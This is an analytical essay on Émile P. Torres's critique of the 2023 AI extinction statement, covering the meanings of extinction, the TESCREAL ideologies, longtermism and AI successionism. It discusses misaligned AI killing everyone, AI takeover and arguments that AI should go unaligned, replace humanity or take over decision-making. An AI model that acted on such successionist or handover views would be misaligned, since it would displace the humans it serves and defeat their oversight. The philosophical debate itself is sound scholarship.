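# Émile P. Torres and the 2023 AI extinction statement: what "human extinction" means

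## The 2023 statement and Torres's reply

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence warning about the risk of extinction from artificial intelligence. Several hundred people signed it, including the chief executives of companies building the most capable systems. Twelve days later the philosopher Émile P. Torres replied in the online magazine Salon with *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (2023). Torres addressed the meaning of "extinction" rather than the likelihood of the danger, and argued that the word has an unusual meaning in the worldview behind the warning. Under that meaning, every member of Homo sapiens could die without "human extinction" occurring, provided that suitable beings lived on.

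News outlets around the world reported the 2023 statement as a warning of human extinction, and most readers probably pictured the death of everyone now alive. If some of the people behind the statement instead had in mind the loss of a future civilisation of enhanced or artificial beings, then they and the public agree on its wording but want different things from it.

### The statement

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." It does not list any proposals.

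The Center was founded in 2022. On its home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, it says its mission is to do safety research, expand the field of safety researchers, and advocate for safety standards. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told the New York Times that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had so far voiced their worries only in private.

Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the day of release. The text went first to a few well-known researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely. It then reached several of the big AI laboratories, where some employees signed. The signatories mentioned in the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also included philosophers, ethicists, legal scholars,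 economists, physicists, political scientists, and scientists who study pandemics, nuclear technology and the climate. A week later, the Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* reported signatories from more than two dozen countries, including China, Russia and India.

In a preamble on the same page, the Center said that people found it hard to speak openly about the most severe risks from advanced AI and that it wanted to make this easier. It also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously, so that each would know that the others did too. Hendrycks described the aim in more political terms in *Statement on AI Extinction*, his post announcing the statement on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. He hoped to move the subject further into the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can voice in public without seeming extreme. In an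 early sign of success, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement and replied that his government was "looking very carefully at this".

Hendrycks had kept the statement short on purpose. He told Roose that a single sentence could unite experts who disagreed about the nature of the risks or about the remedies, and he told Fortune magazine that with a longer text "people might object to small details". In March 2023 another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, had published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in the development of the largest AI models. More than 1,000 people signed it, but few came from the leading laboratories, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained that it lacked technical nuance. But Fortune's columnist, Meyer (2023), suggested in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* that the 2023 extinction statement's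 lack of detail let the heads of AI companies advertise the power of their technology without committing themselves to anything.

Because the statement was kept so short, the Center did not define "extinction". The sentence does not contain the word "human", so a literal reader could ask who or what is supposed to die out. Hendrycks did use the word in the press release, where he spoke of "a threat to human existence", and in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, a report for the Australian broadcaster ABC, where he told Vincent that AI poses "serious risks of human extinction". Both phrases would ordinarily mean that people would die and no more would be born, but neither makes clear whether a world with descendants of humanity but no Homo sapiens would count. There is no sign that the organisers left this point open deliberately, since the disagreements that Hendrycks wanted to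 avoid were about risks and policies.

The first critics objected to the statement for other reasons. Meyer thought it drew attention to remote dangers and away from propaganda and bias, which were already doing harm. He quoted the computational linguist Emily Bender, who wanted people to worry about what companies were doing "in the name of 'A.I.'" rather than about Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Torres agrees with that criticism but set it aside in the Salon article for lack of space and wrote about what "extinction" means.

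### Torres and the TESCREAL bundle

Torres, who uses the pronoun "they", is a philosopher and intellectual historian who mainly studies how people came to think human extinction was possible and whether it would be bad. Their book *Human Extinction: A History of the Science and Ethics of Annihilation* came out in July 2023, a month after the Salon article, and shares its title with their doctoral thesis at Leibniz University Hannover.

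Torres is also a former insider who, for roughly the first decade of their career, identified as a transhumanist, a longtermist and an effective altruist (effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible using evidence and reasoning). They wrote an introduction to existential risks and contributed to the website of the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter. Torres told the writer RU Sirius in an interview for the magazine Mindplex that they had at first been "really critical of" transhumanism when they encountered it in the mid-2000s, and their second published paper attacked it. By May 2023 they were an outsider again, and that month an interview in the American magazine Current Affairs, *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023), introduced them as a prominent public critic of both movements.

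Because of this history, Torres knows the literature well and has a quarrel with the people who wrote it. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a hostile essay in *Asterisk* magazine, Ozy Brennan calls the matter "a personal issue for Torres".

TESCREAL, pronounced "tess-cree-all", is an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres coined it while writing a paper with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on the harms of AI. The paper, "The TESCREAL Bundle: Eugenics and the Promise of Utopia through Artificial General Intelligence", was published in the journal First Monday in April 2024, about a year after the word appeared in newspapers. Its main subject is the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed humans at a wide variety of tasks. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*,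 a page about the paper from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, Torres and Gebru trace the values behind that race to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics.

Four days after the Salon article, Torres went through the acronym's seven movements in the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. The acronym lists them roughly in the order they arose, from the late 1980s on. Organised transhumanism was first called extropianism. Singularitarians expect a moment, perhaps brought on by AI that improves itself, when technology changes too fast for humans to understand. Cosmists look forward to people merging with their machines and leaving biology behind. Rationalism grew up around LessWrong, whose members try to reason better. According to Torres, effective altruism emerged when people from that circle turned to ethics. Torres and Gebru group the seven together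 because the same people helped to found several of them, their memberships have always overlapped, and each movement took ideas from earlier ones.

The argument about extinction depends mostly on two of the seven ideologies. One is transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to change human nature radically. Its supporters discuss changes including lives without ageing, far greater intelligence, control over one's own emotions, and new senses such as bats' echolocation. A being changed enough would be "posthuman", meaning a descendant or creation of humans with capacities far beyond theirs. Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle and regards the ideologies behind the next three letters as variations on it.

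Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. It came out of effective altruism in the early 2010s, and the case for it depends on how many people could exist in the future. Humanity might live on Earth for another billion years and, if it spread into space, for 10⁴⁰ years or more. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whom Torres counts as a leading figure in the bundle, has estimated that the future could hold at least 10⁵⁸ digital people, living in simulated worlds on enormous computers. Torres compares this with the 1.3 billion people who now live in poverty. Longtermists argue that if future people matter as present people do, almost everything of value lies ahead, and making sure that those people come to exist is more urgent than nearly anything one could do for the living. Torres concludes that if AGI killed everyone, a longtermist would regard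 the deaths of 8 billion people as terrible, but would think it much worse that trillions of others would never be born.

### The Salon article

Torres proceeds in two steps, asking first which worldview lies behind the statement and then what "extinction" means to the people who hold it.

Torres describes the worldview as techno-utopian. Its adherents hope to re-engineer humanity, colonise space and fill the universe with trillions of happy people, nearly all of them living in computer simulations. As evidence that industry leaders share these hopes, Torres quotes Altman on using AGI to colonise space and cure all diseases, and notes that Elon Musk shared a paper by Bostrom with the comment that it was probably the most important ever written. The same people, Torres says, developed and popularised the fear that AGI might kill everyone, above all Bostrom in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.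 Torres calls their position a catch-22, because they probably need AGI to reach utopia, but it may destroy them first if they build it carelessly.

In the second step, Torres distinguishes three kinds of extinction: terminal, in which Homo sapiens dies out forever; final, in which it also leaves no successors; and normative, in which it has successors that lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. Torres then imagines two futures. In one, genetic engineering produces a posthuman species and the last ordinary humans die out. In the other, humans build intelligent machines and gradually die out. Torres argues that someone with the TESCREAL outlook would see no tragedy in either future, and might well be pleased, as long as the successors were of the right kind. In support, Torres quotes several authors, including Bostrom, his fellow philosopher Toby Ord, and the roboticist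 Hans Moravec. Torres adds that many in the movement define "humanity" to include both Homo sapiens and any successors that meet certain conditions.

This lets Torres restate the fear of misaligned AI, an AI whose goals conflict with what its makers or humanity want. Such an AI might kill everyone and go on pursuing some pointless goal. For people with the TESCREAL outlook, this would be a catastrophe because humanity's successor would be worthless. Torres writes that Homo sapiens has no significant part in their vision "even if everything goes just right". Torres's "guess" is that virtually all TESCREALists expect the next step to be digital, and that this probably means casting Homo sapiens aside.

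Torres closes by advising anyone who values the human species as it now exists to be "wary of TESCREALists warning about 'extinction'" and to read statements like the Center's with caution.

The headline, with its question "What are the tech-bros worried about?" and its answer "It's not you and me", is much blunter than the article. According to the line below it, leading figures in AI are "not really concerned with the fate of actual humans". In the article, Torres does not claim that everyone who signed is a TESCREAList, only that "many notable signatories are", and repeats this qualification near the end. Editors often write headlines, so the body of the article is the safer guide to what Torres thinks.

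The narrower claim still depends on who counts as a TESCREAList. In Salon, the term means someone who accepts more than one of the seven ideologies. In Truthdig, Torres first requires most or all of them, and later only links to more than one.

### The argument in four premises

Torres does not set the argument out in numbered steps. Put in order, it has four premises.

1. "Extinction" has several meanings. Torres counts at least six in their book and uses three of them in the article: terminal, final and normative extinction.
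2. People who hold the TESCREAL worldview ultimately care only about final and normative extinction. "Ultimately" is Torres's own word, and it concerns what these people value in the end, whatever they may feel about the deaths of those now living.
3. That worldview is the main impetus behind the statement. Torres bases this on the origins of the idea that AGI could cause extinction, and on the sources of the Center's money.
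4. Many notable signatories hold the worldview, though not all of them do.

Torres concludes that the warning is not chiefly about the fate of existing humans.

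## Three meanings of human extinction

Most people who hear the phrase "human extinction" think of what Torres calls terminal extinction, in which Homo sapiens disappears entirely and forever. Final extinction also requires that no successors replace the species. In normative extinction, there are successors, but they lack an attribute or capacity "that one considers to be very important" and that they ought to have.

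The word "forever" rules out a temporary disappearance, such as one that machines later reversed by recreating humans from stored DNA. Torres uses "successor" to mean anything that comes after humans, including a species that humans evolve into, a machine that humans build, and even a machine that kills them. Final extinction always involves terminal extinction, but it can never coincide with normative extinction, because it leaves no successors and normative extinction requires defective ones.

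Normative extinction depends on a judgement about what successors should be like. Torres mainly uses the example of consciousness, and describes a world exactly like ours, where people run experiments, write poetry and cheer for sports teams, except that nobody in it experiences anything. Philosophers call such beings "philosophical zombies". According to Torres, most people with the TESCREAL outlook would consider that world worthless, because they think there can be no value without consciousness. For the same reason, they would think it no better for unconscious machines to replace humanity than for humanity to leave no successors. Others would add further requirements, such as a moral status similar to ours, so that the successors' interests matter morally about as much as human interests do. Because Torres leaves the list of requirements open, two people could agree on every fact about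 a future and still disagree about whether normative extinction had happened in it.

The Salon article leaves out a fourth kind, premature extinction, which Torres discussed alongside these three in the FUTURES Podcast episode *Human Extinction w/ Dr. Émile P. Torres & Prof. Steve Fuller*, recorded in October 2023. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) used "premature extinction" to mean extinction before "technological maturity", the point at which a civilisation has nearly as much productive power and control over nature as it could ever have.

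### A broader sense of "human"

In Salon, Torres claimed that many TESCREALists count suitable successors as part of "humanity" but gave no source, only a sample definition in quotation marks. Torres repeated the claim in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025), this time citing a working paper by the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves, who later signed the 2023 statement, and William MacAskill.

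In a footnote to *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) write that they will use "human" for Homo sapiens and also for "whatever descendants with at least comparable moral status we may have". These descendants may belong to a different species and need not be biological. This definition is close to Torres's sample definition, although the footnote does not mention consciousness.

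The footnote comes in a section that estimates how many people could live in the future. A civilisation that stayed on Earth for a million years might contain 10¹⁴ lives without digital people and 10¹⁸ with them. If it spread across the Milky Way, the figures would be 10³⁶ and 10⁴⁵. Greaves and MacAskill also make their calculation with only 10¹⁴ future lives, assuming no digital minds and no settlements in space. Even then, they estimate that $100 spent on reducing the risks of advanced AI does as much good as saving 100 lives, while $100 spent on malaria nets saves 0.025 lives in the near future. A person could therefore accept their argument for longtermism and care only about biological humans.

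In his 2013 paper, Bostrom defines "humanity" as "Earth-originating intelligent life" and takes "intelligent" to mean capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He sees no reason to think that the boundaries of a biological species match what we have reason to value. In his view, if people changed themselves so much that they could no longer interbreed with present humans, this need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable, depending on what they became.

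The evidence from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) is weaker. In a passage that Torres quotes, Ord writes that fulfilling our potential would probably mean being "transformed into something beyond the humanity of today". The phrase suggests that a later humanity could consist of different beings, but Ord is describing a hope for the future, not defining extinction.

These authors do not always use the broad sense. In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, a 2015 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Torres pointed out that Bostrom's first paper on the subject, from 2002, switched between "Earth-originating intelligent life" and "humankind as a whole". Torres also found that writers more often used "existential risk" for threats to our species. Bostrom still uses both senses in the 2013 paper, where he refers to "the extinction of the human species" when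 discussing whether another intelligent species might evolve afterwards. The confusion extends beyond longtermism. According to the paper *‘Humanity’*, philosophers who write about extinction use the word "humanity" in many ways and do not clearly agree on what it means.

This is enough to establish the first premise. But Torres goes too far in concluding from it that the sentence "I oppose human extinction" is meaningless until the speaker explains the term. A word normally has its ordinary meaning unless the speaker indicates another, as Bostrom, Greaves and MacAskill all did. Torres is right, however, that two people could both say the sentence and want opposite things, if one hoped to preserve the species and the other was indifferent to its survival or even wanted something better in its place.

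### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Bostrom introduced the idea of existential risk to cover more than extinction, though people often treat "extinction" and "existential catastrophe" as synonyms. His 2002 definition, which the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* reproduces, includes any outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His 2013 definition is similar, and he divides existential risks into four classes. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity, perhaps because civilisation collapses permanently or a world government blocks new technology. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects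 and then ruins them.

Bostrom groups such different events together because he measures them by the future they destroy. If a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length lie ahead. If minds can run on computers, his minimum estimate is 10⁵⁴ years of experience. A permanent dictatorship or the ruin of civilisation could destroy nearly all of that future without killing everyone.

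Homo sapiens could also disappear without an existential catastrophe, if its posthuman successors realised this potential. Bostrom even suggests that permanently ruling out any such transformation of human nature "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". It might therefore count as a catastrophe if ordinary humans lived on unchanged for as long as the Earth allowed.

### How AI-risk researchers define the term

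Researchers who study how AI might cause extinction have tended to use the word in its ordinary sense. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, an early survey of technical research on the problem, Critch and Krueger (2020) say they focus on human extinction rather than global catastrophes in general because they wanted a fairly concrete outcome that nearly everyone would agree was important. They chose "the survival of the human species". They also describe their aim as humanity's long-term survival "in co-existence with AI technology", which would not be achieved if happy machines replaced everyone.

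Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October, are stricter still. They define human extinction as the disappearance of all living members of Homo sapiens, so it would not have happened if billions died and some people survived, or if the survivors could no longer have children. They treat two other outcomes separately. One is the permanent loss of the capacity to sustain or rebuild a viable civilisation, and the other is the permanent loss of human influence over where civilisation is going, which could happen while people remained numerous and prosperous. An existential catastrophe occurs if at least one of the three happens:

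E = E_bio ∪ E_civ ∪ E_agency

Avoiding extinction is therefore not enough to avoid catastrophe. One also cannot calculate the chance of avoiding all three outcomes by multiplying the separate chances, because the outcomes may share causes. Sienicki and Sienicki classify biological extinction as existential because they assume it would also end humanity's prospects. They mention successors only in a caveat, which says that anyone who thinks successors could carry those prospects forward would have to define what counts as continuity and revise the classification.

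Not everyone is this careful. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about the long-run effects of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Critch and Krueger report that the median probability of an outcome described as "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)" was 5%. Greaves and MacAskill cite the 5% as an estimate of existential risk. The respondents could have been thinking of everyone's death, permanent tyranny or something else, and we cannot tell which from the figure.

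### Eight possible futures

The table below applies Torres's three definitions to eight futures. The last column applies Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential catastrophe. The entries depend on three assumptions: successors ought to be conscious and to have a moral status like ours, conscious successors make good use of their future, and no other intelligent species evolves on Earth.

| Future | Terminal | Final | Normative | Existential catastrophe |
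|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills everyone | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Modified posthumans arise and Homo sapiens later dwindles away | Yes | No | No | No |
| A paperclip-making AI kills everyone | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Conscious machines peacefully outlast humans | Yes | No | No | No |
| Unconscious machines peacefully outlast humans | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Conscious machines kill everyone and then flourish | Yes | No | No | No |
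| Humans and posthumans live side by side | No | No | No | No |
| Humanity survives but never builds advanced technology | No | No | No | Yes |

The ordinary and broad senses of "human extinction" differ on only three of the eight futures: the one with modified posthumans and the two with conscious machines. In each, Homo sapiens is gone but worthy successors remain. After a pandemic or a takeover by unconscious machines, someone who cares about the species and someone who cares only about worthy successors would both lose what they wanted to protect.

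The paperclip case comes from a thought experiment about misaligned AI. Someone tells a powerful AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it kills everyone because human bodies contain atoms that it can use. The AI outlives its makers and so counts as their successor. Torres calls this "a technological case of parricide". The outcome is terminal extinction because Homo sapiens is gone, but not final extinction, because a successor remains. It is also normative extinction because that successor does nothing but make paperclips.

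Greaves and MacAskill discuss AI takeover, including the paperclip example, under the heading of "non-extinction persistent states", meaning conditions other than extinction in which the world would remain for an extremely long time. They accept that the AI might eliminate human beings, but it might also settle the stars with an enormous workforce of other AIs, whose lives could matter morally, so the future would not be empty. In their usage, strictly applied, the paperclip example would therefore not count as "extinction from AI", although it is the best-known story of AI killing everyone. They still regard such a takeover as a possible catastrophe on the scale of extinction or worse.

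The table also gives the same answers whether conscious machines outlast humans peacefully or murder them. Torres's three definitions depend only on who is left and what they are like, not on how the others disappeared. The only requirements Torres names for successors are consciousness and moral status, and a machine could have both and still be a killer. Requiring successors to be decent as well would separate the two cases, because the murderers' victory would then be normative extinction. Bostrom's definition does not separate them either, but a "no" in the last column does not imply approval, since an event can be an atrocity without destroying the long-term potential of intelligent life.

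### Dying out and having died out

To explain what is wrong with the massacre, one has to consider the process as well as the result. Torres calls the process of dying out "Going Extinct" and the state that follows "Being Extinct". Going Extinct could involve terrible suffering and cut short about 8 billion lives. Being Extinct harms nobody who is alive, but it means that later generations never exist. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people could live over the next ten million years.

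In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated the disagreement over Being Extinct by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the 99% war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the war with no survivors would end human history, which might otherwise continue for a billion years. On this view, as Torres puts it, the badness "skyrockets" when the last person dies. People who reject this view reply that never existing harms nobody, so the badness stops increasing once everyone is dead.

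Torres's own position is closer to that reply. They do not think extinction would be inherently bad if it came about without violence. According to the description of their book on the bookselling site AbeBooks, they argue that extinction would be very bad in most circumstances, "although the outcome might be, on balance, good". If everyone freely chose to have no children, and the last people died contentedly in old age without leaving any successors, Bostrom would have to classify this as an existential catastrophe if it came before technological maturity, but Torres need not see anything bad about it.

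So Torres does not object to terminal extinction as such, and to that extent agrees with the people they criticise, though for different reasons. A longtermist can accept the end of Homo sapiens if worthy successors continue its project, whereas Torres can accept it if nobody is harmed on the way. In the case of the massacre by conscious machines, a longtermist may therefore condemn the killing and still find that most of what mattered in the future had survived, but for Torres the killers' flourishing would not make up for the killing at all. Torres also objects to a few "unelected oligarchs" in the technology industry making decisions that shape everyone's future, and so would object even to a gentle transition if those people imposed it.

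The closing advice in Salon is for readers who "love or value Homo sapiens" as it is now. Such readers might regret the end of the species no matter how gently it happened or what came after. Torres's own ethics doesn't require such a strong attachment to the species.

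## Does wanting posthumans mean accepting the end of Homo sapiens?

A person can hope for posthumans and still want ordinary humans to survive. According to Torres's second premise, people with the TESCREAL outlook do not want both, because they ultimately care only about final and normative extinction. The evidence in Salon is a set of quotations that express at least three attitudes. Some authors want to keep radical change possible, whether or not anyone chooses it. Others hope that people will transform themselves. A few would welcome a world without Homo sapiens, and only their words directly support the premise.

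### The quotations in the Salon article

Toby Ord is the most cautious of the five writers Torres mainly relies on. In the lines Torres quotes from *The Precipice*, Ord warns that "forever preserving humanity as it is now" may squander our legacy, and he expects that reaching our full potential would involve "us being transformed". He objects to keeping humanity unchanged forever, but someone who wanted most people to change and a minority to stay as they are could have written both sentences. The quotations are evidence that Ord wants to keep the option of transformation open and, a little less firmly, that he hopes for it.

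Torres quotes Bostrom twice. In one quotation, from his 2013 paper, Bostrom says that permanently ruling out any transformation of human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe. Torres restates this as the view that failing to create a posthuman species would be an enormous moral tragedy. That is a stronger claim, because people can fail to create posthumans without ruling them out forever. In the other quotation, Bostrom describes transhumanists as seeing human nature as "a half-baked beginning" and hoping that we shall "become posthuman". Neither passage covers people who would decline to be transformed. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe is better evidence for Torres, because the end of Homo sapiens does not meet it if good successors remain. However, an event can still be terrible without meeting that definition.

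Hans Moravec goes much further. In the passages Torres quotes from *Mind Children*, he foresees a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny" and "cheerfully concludes" that humanity has entered its final century. His cheerfulness and his suggestions for speeding up the change show that he supports it as well as predicts it.

The philosopher Derek Shiller argues, in a 2017 paper that Torres quotes, that we have a strong moral reason to leave future generations a much better world if doing so requires a fairly small sacrifice from us, and that replacing our species might be one way to do it. He then presents a "speculative argument" for deliberately causing terminal extinction. He says we should "engineer our extinction" and devote the planet's resources to artificial creatures with better lives. His conclusion depends on the sacrifice being small and the new lives being better, and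 he cautions readers by calling the argument speculative.

Torres attributes to Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, the view that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and that things will almost certainly go well if we let digital minds be free. The wording is that of the physicist Max Tegmark, who summarised what Page had argued in conversation in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. The summary leaves out what would happen to humans. Page seems untroubled by that question, which puts him closer to Moravec than to Ord, but he does not call for humans to disappear.

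Torres also cites William MacAskill's suggestions that AGI could replace human workers, including researchers, as populations shrink, and that humanity's growth may have been good for wild animals if their lives are, on average, worse than not existing. Torres thinks this raises the question of whether biological life has any place in the utopia. But replacing workers is different from replacing a species, and the point about animals, if anything, counts in favour of humans.

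Torres has one argument that does not rely on what anyone has said. At current propulsion speeds, a trip to the Andromeda galaxy would take about 10 billion years, and space is too hostile for bodies like ours, so a civilisation that spreads between the stars will almost certainly consist of digital beings. This is a good reason to think that the TESCREAL vision needs posthumans, but it does not follow that humans must disappear from Earth when posthumans settle space.

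The two authors who openly favour the end of Homo sapiens are also poor representatives of the movement. Moravec wrote before it took shape, and Shiller was testing a speculative argument. Ord and Bostrom are far more central to it, but the quotations from them do not establish the premise.

### Coexistence, replacement and AI successionism

In Salon, Torres allowed that posthumans might live alongside "legacy humans", perhaps keeping them in pens like sheep or at home like dogs. In later writing, Torres names this possibility and argues against it. In the 6 October newsletter article *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) describes a two-step agenda of creating or becoming a new posthuman species and then replacing humanity with it. People who want only the first step hold the coexistence view, while those who want both hold the replacement view, which Torres also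 calls pro-extinctionism.

This improves on the 2023 article because it concedes that wanting posthumans does not logically commit anyone to ending Homo sapiens. Torres now has to show either that particular people want Homo sapiens to end or that this would follow whether they want it or not.

AI successionism is one form of the replacement view. Torres takes the definition from a Vox article by the journalist Sigal Samuel. Successionists regard AI as "our rightful heir" and think it could become morally superior to us. They conclude that it would be wrong to restrain AI or even to align it with human values, and that we should hand the world over to it even if we die out. The statistician Olle Häggström has written about the same view in his newsletter.

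Torres complains that the term "successionism" makes the problem look smaller than it is. Successionists want to build independent machines that displace us "like an invasive species let loose on an island". Many others in Silicon Valley dislike that idea because they want the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves, people who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds. If journalists report only on successionists, readers may assume that everyone who objects to them is defending Homo sapiens. Torres expects people who agree that our species should be replaced to quarrel in public more and more over which kind of replacement is best.

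The difference between the two routes depends on whether a person can survive being uploaded. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, argues that nobody could. A computer can copy an uploaded mind, so there might be one copy in France and another in China, or one could die while the other lived. If both were you, you would be in two places at once, or both alive and dead, which Torres considers incoherent. They quote the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who calls uploading a very technologically sophisticated form of suicide. If that is right, people who hope to upload themselves would only be building replacements with their memories. If it is wrong, all of humanity could upload, and Homo sapiens would be extinct although nobody had died. Many people would still mourn the species, but its end would hardly be comparable to a massacre.

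"Pro-extinctionist" is therefore as ambiguous as "extinction". Torres's more academic paper, *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), distinguishes pro-extinctionist views from "further-loss" views, on which extinction is bad partly because of the future it destroys, and from "equivalence" views, on which only the manner of dying out matters. Bostrom holds a further-loss view of final extinction. Someone with that view could also be a pro-extinctionist about terminal extinction, in the newsletter's sense, if they wanted successors to take our place.

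Some people clearly hold the replacement view, but estimates of how many are anecdotal. Torres cites Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, who told Vox that he meets many AI workers who believe "it would be good to wipe out people", and that some of them think it unethical to have human babies. In June 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in San Francisco on what a "worthy successor" to humankind would be. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), written three weeks after she moved to the city, Ruxandra Teslo reports overhearing people say that it would be acceptable for humans to disappear if something better took their place. But she thinks this position is uncommon and writes that the majority want humanity to survive. Her best example of the minority is *The Silicon Man*, a March 2026 essay in Arena Magazine by Ginevra Davis, who proposes that creating our successors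 might fulfil humanity's purpose. Neither Lanier nor Teslo conducted a survey, though Teslo's account makes it harder to attribute the replacement view to nearly everyone in the movement.

### Would coexistence last?

Torres's main answer is that coexistence would fail in practice. If posthumans were far more capable than us, they would run technology, science, the economy and politics, and humans would have nothing useful to contribute. Yet humans would still consume finite resources that the posthumans could put to uses they considered better. Torres therefore doubts that we would last more than "a brief moment" into the posthuman era. *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026) applies this argument to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human. It argues that a misaligned ASI might kill everyone, but that one aligned with the TESCREAL worldview would "almost certainly"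 end our species too.

The argument works only if powerful beings get rid of whatever is useless to them and uses resources they could use themselves. Humans have often done this, usually by taking over the land other animals lived on, but they also maintain nature reserves and support relatives who will never work again. Much depends on how much posthumans would lose by keeping us. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, nearly all the room for future lives lies beyond Earth, so posthumans who had settled the galaxy would give up almost nothing by leaving Earth to us. However, they would start out on Earth, competing with us for land and energy, and a strict maximiser would want our planet even after acquiring all the others.

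Even if Torres's forecast is right, it does not show what the people pursuing the plan want. Someone who hopes for coexistence and wrongly believes it would last is mistaken, perhaps fatally, but still cares whether Homo sapiens survives. Torres partly accepts this. They write that one can "theoretically" take the first step and reject the second, and that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, would probably never say in public that the species should die out. But in *AI Safety, Explained* (2026), they call the ultimate aims of AI safety, as traditionally conceived, "broadly pro-extinctionist", and so treat a predicted result as an aim. The forecast would be better used as a test. If people became convinced that posthumans would crowd us out and kept working to create them anyway, they would show that they cared more about creating posthumans than about the survival of Homo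 sapiens.

The other way to resist the argument is to find something that would protect useless humans. Law and property already do this for many people. A pensioner with savings and a vote does not have to be productive to stay alive, and humans might similarly own land or shares in a posthuman economy. But somebody has to enforce these rights. If posthumans controlled the courts and the police, as Torres's account of human political irrelevance implies, our rights would be safe only as long as the posthumans' own values led them to respect those rights.

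Those values might be kind. Elon Musk, whose companies build AI, expressed a version of this hope in a podcast with his biographer Walter Isaacson on 20 October 2026. According to a Chinese edition of the interview, 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he expects superintelligence to treat us as we treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without actively ruling us. He wants to give AI a deep curiosity about the universe, so that it will value human civilisation as an interesting product of evolution. The comparison is not very reassuring, because chimpanzees are endangered. A curious superintelligence might also be satisfied with a small sample of humans, or with good records of them.

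Torres replies that the posthumans' values could count against us, citing Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to found the field of AI safety. They quote him as asking whether we are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around. They also report that he compares continuing biological humanity in a posthuman world to deliberately choosing to have a disabled child. The first remark is part of a question, so it is weak evidence that he wants anyone removed. The comparison is more informative. It concerns which children people should bring into the world, so it suggests that humanity would end through falling births rather than killing. A society that adopted this view would still reach terminal extinction, while believing it had acted out of kindness.

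A related dispute concerns futures in which humans survive but no longer make the decisions. Teslo calls this "handover" and finds it alarmingly common among people who sincerely want humanity to live. Scott Alexander, a prominent rationalist writer, has argued that if we built a godlike AI and satisfied ourselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. Torres suspects that Alexander favours replacement, but his proposal does not require anyone to die out. Some critics think survival on those terms is not enough. Zhou (2026) argues in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* that no single force could reconcile everyone's conflicting wills, that a permanent peace would create permanent losers, and that humans are right to put humans first. Torres's three kinds of extinction do not capture this complaint, because people living comfortably under a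 machine's rule are not extinct in any of the three senses.

### Thiel's hesitation and Musk's bootloader

The question reached a larger audience in June 2025, when Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, asked the technology investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated and said there were "so many questions implicit in this". Douthat then asked whether the human race should survive, and Thiel answered, "Yes." Fortune (2025) reported two weeks later that he had "struggled to answer".

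Thiel's hesitation is easier to understand in context. As Torres recounts in *Digital Eugenics*, Douthat had just said that many people in AI saw it as a route to a successor species or to a merger of mind and machine, so "the human race" could have meant the present species or whatever came after it. Thiel then said that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies, but that he would rather keep his body than become a computer program that simulated him. In these answers, Thiel strongly wanted people to be transformed but expressed no wish for machines to replace them. However, a transformed population might no longer be Homo sapiens, and it is unclear from his "Yes" whether he would mind.

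Musk's statement looked much more like an endorsement of replacement. On 3 August 2014 he had written on Twitter that he hoped we were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system. On 5 October 2026 he posted on X, formerly Twitter, that spreading superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

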